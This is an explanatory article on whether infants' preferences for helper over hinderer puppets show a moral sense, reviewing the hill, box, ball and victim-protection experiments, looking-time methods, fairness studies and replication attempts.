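# Do infants' preferences for helpers show a moral sense?

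## What is a moral sense, and how can it be tested before speech?

A moral sense is a capacity to evaluate how agents treat each other, regardless of whether the evaluator gains anything. Adults have this capacity, but developmental psychologists disagree about when it begins. Much of the disagreement concerns how babies behave after watching puppet shows.

*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) describes a puppet show that Kiley Hamlin and Karen Wynn devised for babies of three and five months. A puppet plays with a ball and drops it. A second puppet, called the helper, gives the ball back. In the next round a third puppet, called the hinderer, takes the ball away. The rounds alternate until the baby loses interest, and then an experimenter who doesn't know which puppet did what holds out both. Most five-month-olds reached for the helper.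 That reach may express a judgement about what the two puppets did, or something much simpler.

Freud, Piaget and Kohlberg all held that people begin life as amoral creatures whom parents and society must civilise. Bloom (2010), a psychologist who worked on the early experiments with Hamlin and Wynn, argued against this view in *The Moral Life of Babies*, writing that some sense of good and evil seems "bred in the bone". Hamlin (2013), in *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers*, went further and proposed an innate moral core that stays essentially intact through life and limits how much later experience can change a person's morals. If Hamlin is right, upbringing builds on something already present, but if not, a widely repeated claim about human nature may rest only on which puppets babies happen to like.

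*Are babies moral blank slates?* (Reinecke, 2025) reports that researchers in 37 laboratories repeated the best-known of these experiments with 567 babies and saw no preference for the helper. But *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of 181 results from 4,036 infants and toddlers, estimates that 64 per cent prefer the prosocial figure, the one that benefits another. If they had no preference, the share would be 50 per cent.

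### What the definition asks for

The phrase "apart from any gain" explains why the baby in these studies is a third party, who only watches events that neither help nor harm it. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) started the debate with *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*. They emphasized that their infants had no history with the figures and nothing to gain from what the figures did, and they counted this detachment as one crucial component of genuine moral judgement.

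Testing infants as bystanders doesn't rule out self-interest, because a bystander who has received no benefit from the helper may still expect one. The same paper opens with the need of every social animal to tell friend from foe, and a baby that simply picks out a promising ally would also reach for the helper. The condition about gain is the hardest part of the definition to test.

The definition is also thin. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in their encyclopedia entry *Moral Development*, tie morality to concerns about how people *ought* to treat each other, mainly welfare, rights, justice and fairness. They therefore class infants' liking for helpers as a precursor to morality and date a moral sense to the preschool years. Bloom says moral ideas also involve, among other things, praise and blame, impartiality, and a resistance to being overruled by authority, and he allows that babies may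 have none of these. So two people can agree on every result and still disagree about whether babies have a moral sense, because one uses the thin definition and the other a thicker one.

### A ladder of claims

1. Discrimination: the infant tells the two acts apart.
2. Preference: the infant favours one of the two figures.
3. Social evaluation: the infant favours that figure because of how it treated someone.
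4. Moral evaluation: the infant's liking or disliking responds to what makes conduct right or wrong, such as whether the actor meant it and whether the other party deserved it.
5. Norm: the infant judges, or acts, by a standard of how one ought to behave.

Each step up needs its own evidence. If twenty of twenty-four babies reach for the helper in the ball show, that is good evidence of a preference. It is also evidence of discrimination, since babies who could not tell the two kinds of event apart should split about evenly. It does not yet establish social evaluation. When the helper acts, a ball rolls across the stage and the first puppet catches it, but when the hinderer acts, the ball disappears. A baby who enjoys rolling balls, and likes whichever puppet goes with them, will make the same reach without considering how one puppet treated another.

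Even if the rolling ball is ruled out as the explanation and the baby prefers the helper because it helped, that preference may not be a moral evaluation. The baby might like an accidental helper just as much as a deliberate one.

Bloom himself wrote that babies' reaches support only a modest conclusion, that the helper attracts babies and the hinderer puts them off. He said they do not show that babies believe the helper is good and the hinderer bad. But he added that the preference is special because it depends on how one individual treated another. That is a claim about social evaluation, which the reach alone cannot support, and most experiments in this field try to provide the missing evidence.

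Researchers can test older children for the most demanding level of moral sense by asking them questions. Dahl and Srinivasan report that three- and four-year-olds typically say hitting would be wrong even where no rule forbids it and even if an adult has given permission, giving the reason that hitting causes harm. When Bloom's group asked eighteen-month-olds who was nice, the children picked out the helper. A six-month-old is a preverbal agent, meaning that observers must infer its motives from behaviour because, like other animals, it cannot report them in words.

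### The four measures

Babies can do little that researchers can measure. They can move their eyes, and by about five months they can reach for things. Each measure below is therefore a behavioural proxy, an observable act that stands in for a capacity or motive that nobody can observe. A session takes about fifteen minutes, usually on a parent's lap. Bloom estimates that about a quarter of the babies in this kind of study drop out, mostly because they fall asleep or get fussy.

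These tests usually begin with habituation, which means repeating an event until the infant's looking time falls below a set level, so that the event counts as familiar. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2010), in *Three-month-olds show a negativity bias in their social evaluations*, used it with the hill test, in which a wooden climber with googly eyes tries and fails to get up a hill, and then one block bumps it to the top or another bumps it to the bottom. Each event lasted 11 seconds. Once the pushing block had left the stage, an observer timed how long the baby kept looking at the scene, stopping when the baby looked away for two seconds or after 30 seconds. The events alternated until three looks in a row added up to less than half the total of the first three, or until the baby had seen fourteen events.

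Habituation shows that a baby has lost interest in the events, but does not by itself show which figure the baby likes. In a later hill study, *An Eye on Animacy and Intention* (Hamlin, 2015), babies aged six to eleven months looked equally long after helping and after hindering, including a group that later chose the helper by a wide margin.

Manual choice records which of two figures an infant reaches for. In Hamlin's 2015 version, the parent turned the chair away from the screen, closed their own eyes and held the baby firmly around the lower abdomen, because babies reach better with support there. The experimenter held up a white board with the two figures about 30 centimetres apart, caught the baby's eye, lowered the board to within reach and asked, "Who do you like?" The first figure the baby touched while looking at it counted as the choice. A trial ends with the touch, so it has no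 fixed length, and each baby makes only one choice. Babies who touch neither figure are excluded from the sample, as five were in that experiment. Salvadori and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, attribute the method's appeal to its simple logic: if infants distinguish the two acts by their social value and evaluate each character accordingly, they should come to prefer one character. But researchers want to infer the evaluation from the preference, and that inference is much less secure.

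Three-month-olds cannot reach reliably, so researchers compare how long they look at each of two things shown together, a method called preferential looking. A trial typically lasts 30 seconds. Woo and colleagues used this method with eleven-month-olds over video calls to their homes. After eight rounds of the ball show, the helper and the hinderer, both rabbits, appeared on opposite sides of the screen and clapped while a recorded voice asked "Who do you like?" three times. The infants looked at the helper for 10.06 seconds on average and at the hinderer for 6.58, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper.

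Looking longer at something need not mean liking it, as Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom acknowledged in 2010. To check, they used videos from the 2007 study to time how long eleven six-month-olds looked at each character before reaching for one. All eleven reached for the helper, and ten had looked at it longer first. This is only modest reassurance. Since none chose the hinderer, the check could not show whether babies who prefer the hinderer look longer at it.

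Researchers using the violation-of-expectation method also measure looking time, but they interpret it differently. They show the infant a series of events and take a longer look at one of them as a sign that the infant did not expect it. Psychologists first used the method to study babies' grasp of physics, with seemingly impossible events such as a block staying in mid-air after its support has gone. In the 2007 paper by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, infants saw the climber settle next to the helper or the hinderer, and each trial ran until the baby looked away for two seconds or 60 seconds had passed. Ten-month-olds looked for 4.96 seconds when the climber joined the hinderer and 3.82 seconds when it joined the helper. Six-month-olds showed no reliable difference.

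So a long look is taken as liking in preferential looking, but as surprise in the test with the climber. The first tests the baby's own attitude to the figures, while the second tests how the baby expects the climber to feel about them.

The 2007 study's famous result, that almost all infants of six and ten months preferred the helper, came from recording which character they reached for. Bloom explains that his team thought what a baby reaches for is a reliable indicator of what it wants. The looking test alone would have given them nothing to report for six-month-olds. General doubts about looking times therefore do not by themselves undermine this finding. However, one choice per baby does not show how strong the preference is. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reports a test run in 37 laboratories, also used manual choice,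 so a switch from reaching to looking cannot explain why its result differed from that of the 2007 study.

### Counterbalancing, controls and chance

Woo and colleagues dressed one of their two rabbits in a pink shirt and the other in a yellow one. If the helper always wore pink, infants who liked pink would appear to like helpers. Colour would then be a confound, a feature that varies together with the one under study and could explain the result instead. Counterbalancing deals with this by giving each shape, colour and side to the helper for half of the infants. Two colours, two sides and two orders of appearance made eight versions of the rabbit show, and each baby saw one, picked at random. A preference for pink then leads half the babies towards the helper and half towards the hinderer, so it averages out.

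Researchers can swap a feature between the helper and the hinderer for half of the babies only if they can separate it from the helping. They can't swap the rolling ball, because a hinderer that rolls the ball back becomes a helper.

To test whether babies are responding to a physical feature such as upward motion, researchers use a nonsocial control, a matched display in which an inert object replaces the agent. In the 2010 study, some of the three-month-olds saw the two blocks push a red disc that had no eyes and never moved by itself. One block pushed it up the hill and the other pushed it down, but there was no agent to help or hinder. When the climber was an agent, ten of twelve babies looked longer at the helper. With the disc, five of twelve looked longer at the block that pushed upward, as one would expect if babies had no preference for upward pushing itself.

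The control removes the climber's eyes, self-propelled movement and visible striving all at once, and Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom conceded that it cannot show which of these the babies need. A more important problem for the ladder is that the control also removes anything attractive in the climber's own movements, so it cannot rule that out as the reason for the preference.

A result such as "ten of twelve" is meaningful only when compared with the chance level, which is the result expected from babies with no preference. When babies choose between two figures, that level is one half. In Hamlin's 2015 experiment, 20 of 24 babies chose the helper after watching one set of hill videos. If babies chose at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about twice in a thousand experiments. After another set, 9 of 24 chose the helper. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about three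 times in ten, so this result does not show a preference in either direction.

By the same arithmetic, a small study can easily miss a real preference. With twelve babies, at least ten must choose the same figure for the result to meet the conventional threshold, which is a probability under one in twenty of a split at least that uneven if babies chose at random. If 64 per cent of babies prefer the helper, as the meta-analysis estimates, a study of twelve will get ten or more helper choices only about one time in seven.

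## What did the helper and hinderer experiments find?

This research began in 2007, when Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom offered 28 infants a choice between the helper and the hinderer from the hill test, and 26 reached for the helper. The result did not hold up in the largest repeat. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports that 49 per cent of infants in that study chose the helper. But the original result looked convincing in 2007, especially as the team had run two further experiments to address the obvious objections.

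### The climber on the hill

The figures were wooden blocks about nine centimetres across, with large googly eyes, and the hill was a green slope rising 43 centimetres. Hamlin's fullest account of the show is in *An Eye on Animacy and Intention*. The climber, a red disc, starts at the bottom and goes easily up a gentle incline to a landing, where it wiggles back and forth. It then tries a steeper incline, gets a third of the way up and comes back down, then gets two thirds of the way up and comes down again. It slows as it goes up, as if fighting gravity, and speeds up as it comes down, as if falling. The experimenters fixed its pupils to point up the hill, while the other figures' pupils could move.

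These details matter because pushing the climber up the hill helps it only if it wants to reach the top. A baby who didn't recognize that goal would see only one block pushing another.

On the third attempt, the helper comes in from below and bumps the climber twice, pushing it to the top. The climber bounces up and down for several seconds, as though pleased, and the helper leaves down the hill. In the other version, the hinderer comes in from above and bumps the climber down twice. The climber rolls end over end to the bottom, and the hinderer leaves over the top. The helper and hinderer were usually a blue square and a yellow triangle, and each shape was the helper for half of the infants.

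The infants watched the two versions in turn until they reached the habituation criterion. Then an experimenter who did not know which figure was the helper offered them both. Fourteen of the sixteen ten-month-olds reached for the helper, and so did all twelve six-month-olds.

### What the numbers rule out

If babies have no preference, each reach is like a fair coin toss, so the probability that all twelve reaches go to the helper is one half to the twelfth power, or 1 in 4,096. A two-sided test also counts the equally unlikely result that all twelve go to the hinderer, which doubles the probability to 2 in 4,096, or about 0.0005.

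Fourteen of the sixteen ten-month-olds chose the helper. If each infant had chosen at random, there would be 65,536 equally likely sets of choices. The helper gets fourteen choices in 120 of these, fifteen in 16, and sixteen in one, for a total of 137. Doubling that to include equally uneven results in favor of the hinderer gives 274 in 65,536, or a probability of about 0.004.

Hamlin and colleagues reported p-values half as large as these because they used one-sided tests, which count only splits in the helper's favour. The choice of test doesn't change the conclusion for results this lopsided, but it does for some of the smaller groups below.

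So the babies were almost certainly not reaching at random. But the calculation doesn't show why they chose as they did. Its result would be the same if every baby had chosen the helper because the climber bounced after the helper's push, as critics later proposed.

The parents could also have influenced the babies' choices. The babies sat on their parents' laps, and in this experiment Hamlin and colleagues told the parents not to interfere but did not ask them to close their eyes. A parent who had watched the show might have leaned slightly towards the helper without meaning to. This is probably not the explanation, since the parents in Hamlin's 2015 repeat closed their eyes and 20 of 24 babies still chose the helper.

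The strength of the preference is also uncertain. If the true share of babies who prefer the helper is 64 per cent, as the meta-analysis estimates, all twelve babies would choose the helper in only about one experiment in two hundred. Either chance produced an unusual sample of six-month-olds in 2007, or something about that show and laboratory produced a much stronger preference than most later studies have found.

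### The inert disc and the neutral block

To rule out a simple liking for upward movement, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom ran the nonsocial control on new groups of infants, with the eyeless red disc in place of the climber. Half of the ten-month-olds and a third of the six-month-olds chose the block that pushed the disc upwards.

With only twelve babies in a group, a null result means little by itself, so the important comparison is between the babies who saw a climber and those who saw an inert disc. The difference is large at six months (twelve of twelve against four of twelve, p = 0.001) and much less secure at ten months (p = 0.04). The experiments also differed in that parents closed their eyes while the babies chose between the blocks that had pushed the disc.

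The other follow-up tested whether babies who pick the helper over the hinderer are drawn to the helper, put off by the hinderer, or both. Hamlin and colleagues added a neutral block, which moved up or down the hill along the same path as the helper or hinderer but never touched the climber. Thirty-two new infants each saw the neutral block alternate with either the helper or the hinderer, and then chose between the two.

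| Choice offered | Ten-month-olds | Six-month-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Helper over hinderer | 14 of 16 (0.004) | 12 of 12 (0.0005) |
| Block pushing inert disc up over block pushing it down | 6 of 12 (1.0) | 4 of 12 (0.39) |
| Helper over neutral | 7 of 8 (0.07) | 7 of 8 (0.07) |
| Neutral over hinderer | 7 of 8 (0.07) | 7 of 8 (0.07) |

*The figures in brackets are two-sided probabilities of a split at least that uneven if babies chose at random.*

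At both ages, the babies mostly preferred the helper to the neutral block and the neutral block to the hinderer. Hamlin and colleagues concluded that infants are attracted to helpers and separately averse to hinderers. A liking for blocks that touch other blocks can't explain these choices, because it would have made babies reject the neutral block in both comparisons. Nor can a liking for blocks that stay apart from others, which would have made them choose the neutral block in both.

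The groups are tiny, though. The 2007 paper gives a one-sided probability of 0.035 for seven out of eight, but the two-sided probability is 0.07, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The pattern becomes convincing only when one combines the two ages, giving fourteen of sixteen in each comparison, or compares the two conditions directly. The babies treated the neutral block differently depending on what they had seen it paired with, and at each age the probability of so large a difference by chance is 0.01.

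### What Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom took this to mean

Since the babies' preference disappeared with the inert disc, when there was nobody to help, Hamlin and colleagues took this preference to be a response to the social side of the events and not to how the blocks moved. In a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Origins of Morality*, they also stress that the infant is an "unaffected, unrelated (and therefore unbiased) third party" who is nonetheless judging the value of a social act. In their view, the babies' evaluations therefore had at least one crucial component of genuine moral judgement.

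Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom wrote that many aspects of a full moral system lie beyond a preverbal infant, but that the capacity to evaluate individuals by how they treat others "may serve as the foundation for moral thought and action". This is a claim about what morality could develop from, so one can accept it and still deny that a six-month-old has any idea of right and wrong.

The researchers also made a bolder claim about the origins of this ability to judge others by their behavior. They argued that hunting in groups, sharing food and going to war together benefit participants only if they can tell contributors from freeloaders. The ability would therefore have been useful to our ancestors, and its early appearance in babies fits the idea that it is an adaptation. A 2007 Yale news release, reproduced in Medical Xpress' *Babies prefer good Samaritans* (2007), quotes them as calling the ability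 "universal and unlearned".

The experiments give only modest support to the idea that the preference is universal and unlearned. All the infants came from the area around New Haven, Connecticut, so the study could not show that the preference is universal. Infants showed it at six months, but by then they could have learned it from people who feed them, comfort them and hand back what they drop.

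The evolutionary argument is also in slight tension with the moral one. It explains why preferring helpers would benefit the individual, whereas the moral argument depends on the baby having nothing at stake. The two are compatible only if evolution gave babies a disinterested liking for helpers that happened to serve their interests.

### The box and the ball

If babies evaluate helping as such, they should also prefer helpers in stories that don't involve a hill. Hamlin and Wynn (2010) tried two new stories in *Young infants prefer prosocial to antisocial others*, using hand puppets instead of wooden blocks.

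In one experiment, a puppet wants a rattle that is inside a transparent box. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* describes the show in detail, because Salvadori and colleagues restaged it as faithfully as they could. Before the show, an experimenter twice opens the box in front of the baby, takes out the rattle, shakes it and puts it back, so that the baby knows what the puppet will be trying to get. On stage, the puppet looks at the rattle twice, jumps onto the front of the lid and tries four times to open it without success. On the fifth attempt, either the helper takes hold of a corner and the two open the box together, or the hinderer slams the lid shut and the first puppet lies down beside the box without the rattle.

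In the box show, twelve of sixteen nine-month-olds chose the helper, which is weaker evidence than the hill result. If infants chose at random, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur nearly 8% of the time, and one at least this favourable to the helper just under 4% of the time. Whether the result meets the usual 5% threshold therefore depends on whether one thinks a one-sided test is appropriate. Salvadori and colleagues found no reliable preference when they repeated the experiment.

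In the other story, the ball show, most five-month-olds reached for the helper. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Moral Reasoning in Infants* adds that once the ball has rolled away and another puppet has picked it up, the first puppet turns towards it and opens its arms, as if asking for the ball back. Like the climber's upturned eyes, this gesture shows what the puppet wants. Woo and colleagues report that three-month-olds looked longer at the puppet that returned the ball.

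Hamlin and Wynn also ran a new version of the inert-disc control, in which the puppets helped or hindered a pair of pliers instead of another puppet. The babies showed no preference. If they had only liked whichever puppet went with an opening lid or a returning ball, they should have preferred that puppet here too.

The ball and box shows have no hill and no bouncing climber, so they avoid objections that apply only to the 2007 hill show. Hamlin later combined the results from all three shows and found that 179 of 215 infants, or 83 per cent, chose the helper, a figure that served as the benchmark for some years.

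### Protecting a victim

In all these shows, one character fails at a task and another makes it easier or harder. In *Preverbal infants affirm third-party interventions that protect victims from aggressors*, Kanakogi, Inoue, Matsuda and colleagues (2017), a group in Japan, used animations of simple shapes to test whether infants also favour a figure that protects another from attack. Kanakogi (2018) gives the numbers in a public lecture, *赤ちゃんは生まれながらに正しく，やさしいのか？* ("Are babies born just and kind?").

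In one experiment, twenty six-month-olds saw animations of a light-blue ball chasing and bumping into a yellow ball while a cube watched from a distance. In one version, the cube moved between the balls and stopped the attack. In the other, a cube of a different colour moved off in another direction. The infants saw each version four times, in alternation, and then an experimenter offered them real cubes like the ones on the screen. Seventeen chose the cube that had intervened (two-sided p ≈ 0.003). They had looked equally long at both versions, so they were not simply choosing the cube they had seen more of.

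The two cubes finished in different places on the screen, which may have affected the babies' choices, and babies might also like anything that prevents a collision. Kanakogi and colleagues therefore repeated the show with balls that had no eyes and did not move by themselves, and the babies split ten to ten between the cubes. In case babies liked any cube that joined in with others, the researchers also repeated it with balls that interacted harmlessly. The split was eight to twelve, so the babies favored the cube that intervened only when it stopped an attack.

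Kanakogi's group had adapted the attack scene from its own earlier experiment, in which ten-month-olds watched one shape attack another and then, given a choice between the two, reached for the victim. To check that the infants were not just afraid of the attacker, the group ran the test again with a neutral object paired with either the attacker or the victim. Kanakogi interprets the infants' approach to the victim as a primitive form of sympathy. That may be right, but the victim had done nothing good. It had only been chased and hit. If babies reach for a victim out of sympathy, then reaching for a figure does not always mean they are judging its conduct, and it takes further evidence to show that they are doing so when they reach for a helper.

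According to Kanakogi, adults who watched animations like the attack scene readily described the relations between the shapes but, unlike infants, generally preferred neither of them. Kanakogi leaves open whether this result came from using geometric shapes, which would be a flaw in the method, or from a real change in people's sympathies as they grow up.

Another of the 2017 experiments tested whether infants' preferences depended on the cube's intention. Both cubes stopped the attack, one on purpose and the other by accident. With twenty infants in each age group, the ten-month-olds favoured the cube that acted on purpose and the six-month-olds did not. Kyoto University's *Japanese research into the roots of justice* (2017), a news release, presents the whole study as a sign that the sense of justice is innate. But on this evidence, six-month-olds do not yet take intention into account,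 which most adults would think essential to justice, and they come to do so by ten months, through either learning or maturing.

The remaining two experiments tested whether six-month-olds understood that the cube was acting against the attacker and for the victim, as they must to see it as a protector. Kanakogi and colleagues tested each part with sixteen babies, using the violation-of-expectation method. They measured how long the babies looked at events that fitted this understanding and events that did not, and concluded that six-month-olds grasp both parts. They could not have concluded this from the reaches alone, because a baby who simply liked to see an attack end would have chosen the same cube.

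## What does a longer look show?

Researchers can reasonably interpret a long look as liking in one test and as surprise in another, as they do in the hill studies, if they choose the interpretation beforehand. The problem arises when babies look longer at the event nobody predicted, because researchers then have to choose an interpretation after seeing the result. This has happened more than once in studies of infant morality.

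### How to tell surprise from novelty

A baby may also look longer at something because it is new. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, explain how researchers learned to separate novelty from surprise in experiments on physical objects. In a 1985 experiment, infants of five and a half months watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box in the screen's path. In one event the screen stopped at 120 degrees, where it would meet the hidden box. In the other it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished. Infants looked longer at the full swing, even though it was already familiar.

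The babies had already grown bored with the full swing, so a baby who cared only about novelty should have looked longer at the shorter one. When the experimenters put the box beside the screen's path instead of in it, the difference in looking time disappeared.

Another of these experiments used toy rabbits. A tall rabbit passed behind a screen with a window in its upper half and failed to appear in the window. Infants looked longer at this than at the same trip by a rabbit too short to be seen in the window. But infants who had first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, looked equally long at both events. They seem to have worked out that one rabbit stopped behind the screen and another came out. If infants had looked longer only because they liked tall rabbits, it is hard to see why seeing two of them first would remove the difference.

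Margoni and colleagues defend the surprise reading, but only with controls of this kind. Simpler processes, such as a preference for familiar things, can also lengthen a look, so they hold that researchers must evaluate these alternatives before crediting infants with an expectation. The test with the climber has no control as neat as the second rabbit, and its results have pointed in both directions.

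### Where the climber goes next

In 2003 Kuhlmeier, Wynn and Bloom showed infants a computer animation of the hill story and then, in a new setting, showed the climber approaching the helper or the hinderer. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the climber approached the helper. The researchers concluded in *Attribution of Dispositional States by 12-Month-Olds* that infants of that age can use what an actor did in one context to interpret its future actions in another. In the 2007 study by Hamlin and colleagues, ten-month-olds instead looked longer when the climber approached the hinderer.

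Wynn and Bloom worked on both studies, and both times the researchers concluded that infants connect the climber's choice with how the others had treated it. But they took the long look in 2003 as a preference for seeing the climber go to its helper, and in 2007 as surprise at seeing it go to its hinderer. Kasperbauer (2012), in *Social Evaluations of 7- and 8-Month-Old Infants*, describes Wynn's attempt to reconcile the results. Infants tend to look longer at what fits their experience when a display is complex or unfamiliar, and at what is new once they find the display easy. The shapes in the 2003 animation had no faces, and Wynn suggests this made them hard to follow, so infants looked longer at the outcome that fitted the story. In a later animation the shapes had faces, and infants of nine and twelve months looked longer when the climber approached the hinderer. On Wynn's account, the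 faces made the story easy enough for infants to attend to the outcome that did not fit.

Later work, though limited, is consistent with this account. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2015), in *The Development of Infants’ Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions*, adapted the 2003 animations and gave the shapes eyes and a nose. Each twelve-month-old then saw the climber approach one of the two figures on a screen without hills. Infants looked for 26.7 seconds on average when it approached the hinderer and 11.0 seconds when it approached the helper. Each group had only eight infants, but the difference is large and in the direction that Wynn's account predicts.

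The account still needs a way to predict how hard a display will be for a given baby. Without one, longer looking at either outcome would support the claim that infants understand the climber's preference, and only equal looking could count against it. Even equal looking would be ambiguous, because if some babies in a group still prefer the familiar outcome while others have moved on to the novel one, their looking times could average out to no difference.

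Because the experimenters counterbalanced the shapes, babies who look reliably longer at one approach must remember what happened on the hill and connect it with that approach. This is true whichever approach they look at longer, but the claim that infants *expect* the climber to go to the helper depends on the direction of the difference.

In the 2007 study, all twelve six-month-olds reached for the helper, but they looked about equally long whichever figure the climber joined. According to Scientific American, six-month-olds can evaluate others but can't yet infer that the climber is evaluating others too, which would take a rudimentary theory of mind (an understanding that others have mental states of their own). Lee and colleagues likewise argue that working out someone else's attitude is harder than having one.

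Kasperbauer tried to find the age at which the change happens. All eleven seven-month-olds reached for the helper, but they looked for 17.8 seconds on average when the climber approached the hinderer and 16.6 when it approached the helper, which is no real difference. The eight-month-olds also looked about equally long at both. If these null results are real, infants begin to predict the climber's choice at around nine months. But only ten or eleven infants at each age took the looking test. The eight-month-olds also split eight to seven in the reaching test, which is hard to fit into a simple account of development.

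The climber test is also weak evidence of a moral sense because the climber is not a third party. One figure helped it and the other pushed it down the hill, so a baby who expects it to go back to the helper may only be expecting it to look after its own interests. A baby could expect that without having any opinion of the helper. The ten-month-olds' long looks are good evidence that they followed the story, which they would need to do to judge the characters, but the looks don't show that they made such a judgement.

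### A bias against hinderers

The claim that three-month-olds evaluate others rests only on how long they look, which researchers take as a sign of liking. In their 2010 study, Hamlin and colleagues first tested the helper against the hinderer, then ran a second experiment that paired each figure with a neutral block like the one in the 2007 study.

| Pair shown | Mean looking time | Looked longer at the first |
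|---|---|---|
| Helper and hinderer | 13.1 s and 6.2 s | 10 of 12 |
| Neutral block and hinderer | 12.3 s and 2.9 s | 10 of 12 |
| Helper and neutral block | 8.2 s and 8.6 s | 6 of 12 |
| Block pushing inert disc up and block pushing it down | 7.9 s and 10.9 s | 5 of 12 |

The babies looked much less at the hinderer than at the neutral block, but they did not look longer at the helper than at the neutral block. Hamlin and colleagues called this a negativity bias, meaning that three-month-olds are averse to those who hinder but not yet attracted to those who help. The older infants in the 2007 study had also favoured the helper over the neutral block. An early aversion would make sense if avoiding harmful individuals matters more to survival than finding useful ones.

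The evidence for the asymmetry is weaker than the evidence for the aversion. Showing a bias requires a difference between the two neutral-block conditions. The counts of infants (ten of twelve against six of twelve) do not differ reliably (p = 0.19), though the difference in looking times does pass the usual threshold for significance. Hamlin and colleagues point out that the babies may not have seen that the helper was helping, in which case the null result is not evidence of how they feel about help.

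The name "negativity bias" is also odd. In adults, it partly means paying more attention to negative information, but these babies paid less attention to the negative character. The result counts as a negativity bias only if a short look means dislike. Hamlin and colleagues had checked that six-month-olds look longer at the figure they then reach for, but looking and reaching do not always agree. *Rudimentary Sympathy in Preverbal Infants* reports both measures for the Japanese experiment in which one shape attacked another. Infants looked at the victim for 8.2 seconds and at the aggressor for 8.3, yet 16 of 20 reached for the victim.

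Perhaps the infants liked the victim and also kept an eye on the attacker. Whatever the reason, they showed a clear preference when reaching but not when looking. So the three-month-olds may have had a preference even though they looked equally at the helper and the neutral block, and the bias against hinderers may partly come from a measure that misses some preferences.

### Unequal shares: "usually" or "should"?

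In a typical study of fairness, a cartoon animal hands out strawberries or coloured discs to two others, and infants look longer when it divides them unequally, which researchers take as a sign of surprise. *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers* reports that experimenters have found this sensitivity at four, nine, ten, twelve and fifteen months.

Infants also look longer at a box that hangs in mid-air. Researchers take this to mean that infants expect boxes to fall, not that they think boxes ought to. With the strawberries, infants may think that the animal *should* share equally, or only that animals usually do.

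Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025), in *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, make the best case for "should". They start from a sixth-century code of Roman law, which defines justice as the will to give each person their due, and find four features in that definition: impartiality, agency (only an agent's treatment of other agents can be just or unjust), obligation, and conflicting claims. Then they ask which of these appear in infants.

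Looking-time studies provide good evidence that infants are sensitive to impartiality and agency. Infants do not look longer when experimenters only reveal that one animal has more than another, so they are responding to the act of dividing and not to uneven piles. When inert objects replace the recipients, infants show no preference for whoever made the symmetrical movements. Toddlers also expect rewards to match the work each recipient did, unless the person handing out the rewards could not have known who worked.

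In other findings from the same review, toddlers seem to be predicting what a distributor will do rather than judging what it should do. When there is not enough to go round, they expect a distributor to favour its own group. They also look longer when a distributor favours a subordinate character over a dominant one, which suggests that they expected the dominant one to get more. Surian and colleagues add that the toddlers may have been wondering what the dominant character would do next. Either way, few adults would say that one ought to favour the powerful, though many would predict it. If a long look at an unequal division is evidence of a norm, then a long look here is evidence of a norm of favouring the powerful.

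Ten-month-olds who had watched someone help expected that person to divide things fairly, but they did not expect this of someone who had hindered. Surian and colleagues think the infants were representing moral character, and they may be right. But people who have behaved badly are still obliged to share fairly, even if we stop predicting that they will, so the infants' expectation looks more like a prediction than a judgment about what someone ought to do.

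Surian and colleagues look for evidence of obligation in studies of praise, reward and punishment. Nine-month-olds looked longer when a bystander hit the fair distributor with a stick than when it hit the unfair one. Seventeen-month-olds expected a leader to step in when a member of its group took more than its share, but did not expect this of an ordinary member. Infants therefore seem to expect consequences for the sharer, as well as predicting how it will share. Surian and colleagues nonetheless say that the link to obligation is weak, because people also reward and punish out of liking, dislike or a wish to control others. They call the evidence for obligation consistent but not conclusive. They find no direct evidence on conflicting claims, and they doubt whether these are a necessary part of the concept of justice.

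The direction of infants' looking is hard to interpret here too. Thirteen-month-olds who heard scolding looked longer at the unfair distributor, which matched the scolding. Fifteen-month-olds who heard praise also looked longer at the unfair distributor, which did not match the praise, and scolding had no reliable effect on them. Surian and colleagues count both results as signs that infants link praise and blame to fairness. Elsewhere in their review, they count four-month-olds' longer looks at a distributor who tried to share fairly as a sign of liking.

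Upbringing matters as well. In the one published comparison with small-scale societies that Surian and colleagues found, Swedish infants aged 12 to 20 months looked longer at unequal divisions than at equal ones. Infants from the Kikuyu of Kenya looked equally long at both kinds, and infants from the Samburu, also of Kenya, looked longer at equal divisions. These differences would be expected if infants learn how people around them usually share. The infants could still be applying a norm, since children also learn norms from their surroundings, but the results count against treating the Swedish pattern as a universal starting point.

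Repeated unfairness could help show whether infants hold a norm of fair sharing or only predict that people will share fairly. Margoni and colleagues argue that surprise leads infants to revise their model of the world. An infant who only predicts fairness should therefore stop being surprised after seeing one distributor after another give everything to a favourite. If the infant still avoided those distributors after the surprise had worn off, or still expected others to correct them, a norm would be the better explanation. Surian and colleagues want more direct tests of this kind, partly because recent results suggest that even preschoolers do not treat unfair sharing as a moral violation.

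### Watching infants watch the climber

Eye-tracking records where a baby looks from moment to moment, which gives more detail than total looking time. In *Mechanisms of social evaluation in infancy*, Tan and Hamlin (2021) used it to study how babies who prefer the helper watch the story differently. They showed 34 five-month-olds an animated hill show. After three helping and three hindering videos, a picture of the two characters appeared for 30 seconds. The infants then saw six more videos and the picture again.

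Across both pictures combined, infants showed no preference for the helper, with 17 of 34 looking longer at it. After all twelve videos, however, 23 of 34 looked longer at the helper, for 4.4 seconds on average against 3.4 for the hinderer. Tan and Hamlin treat this result as exploratory because they had not planned to analyse the pictures separately. They suggest that six videos are too few for babies of this age, whose attention to the scenes had fallen by only about a third by the end.

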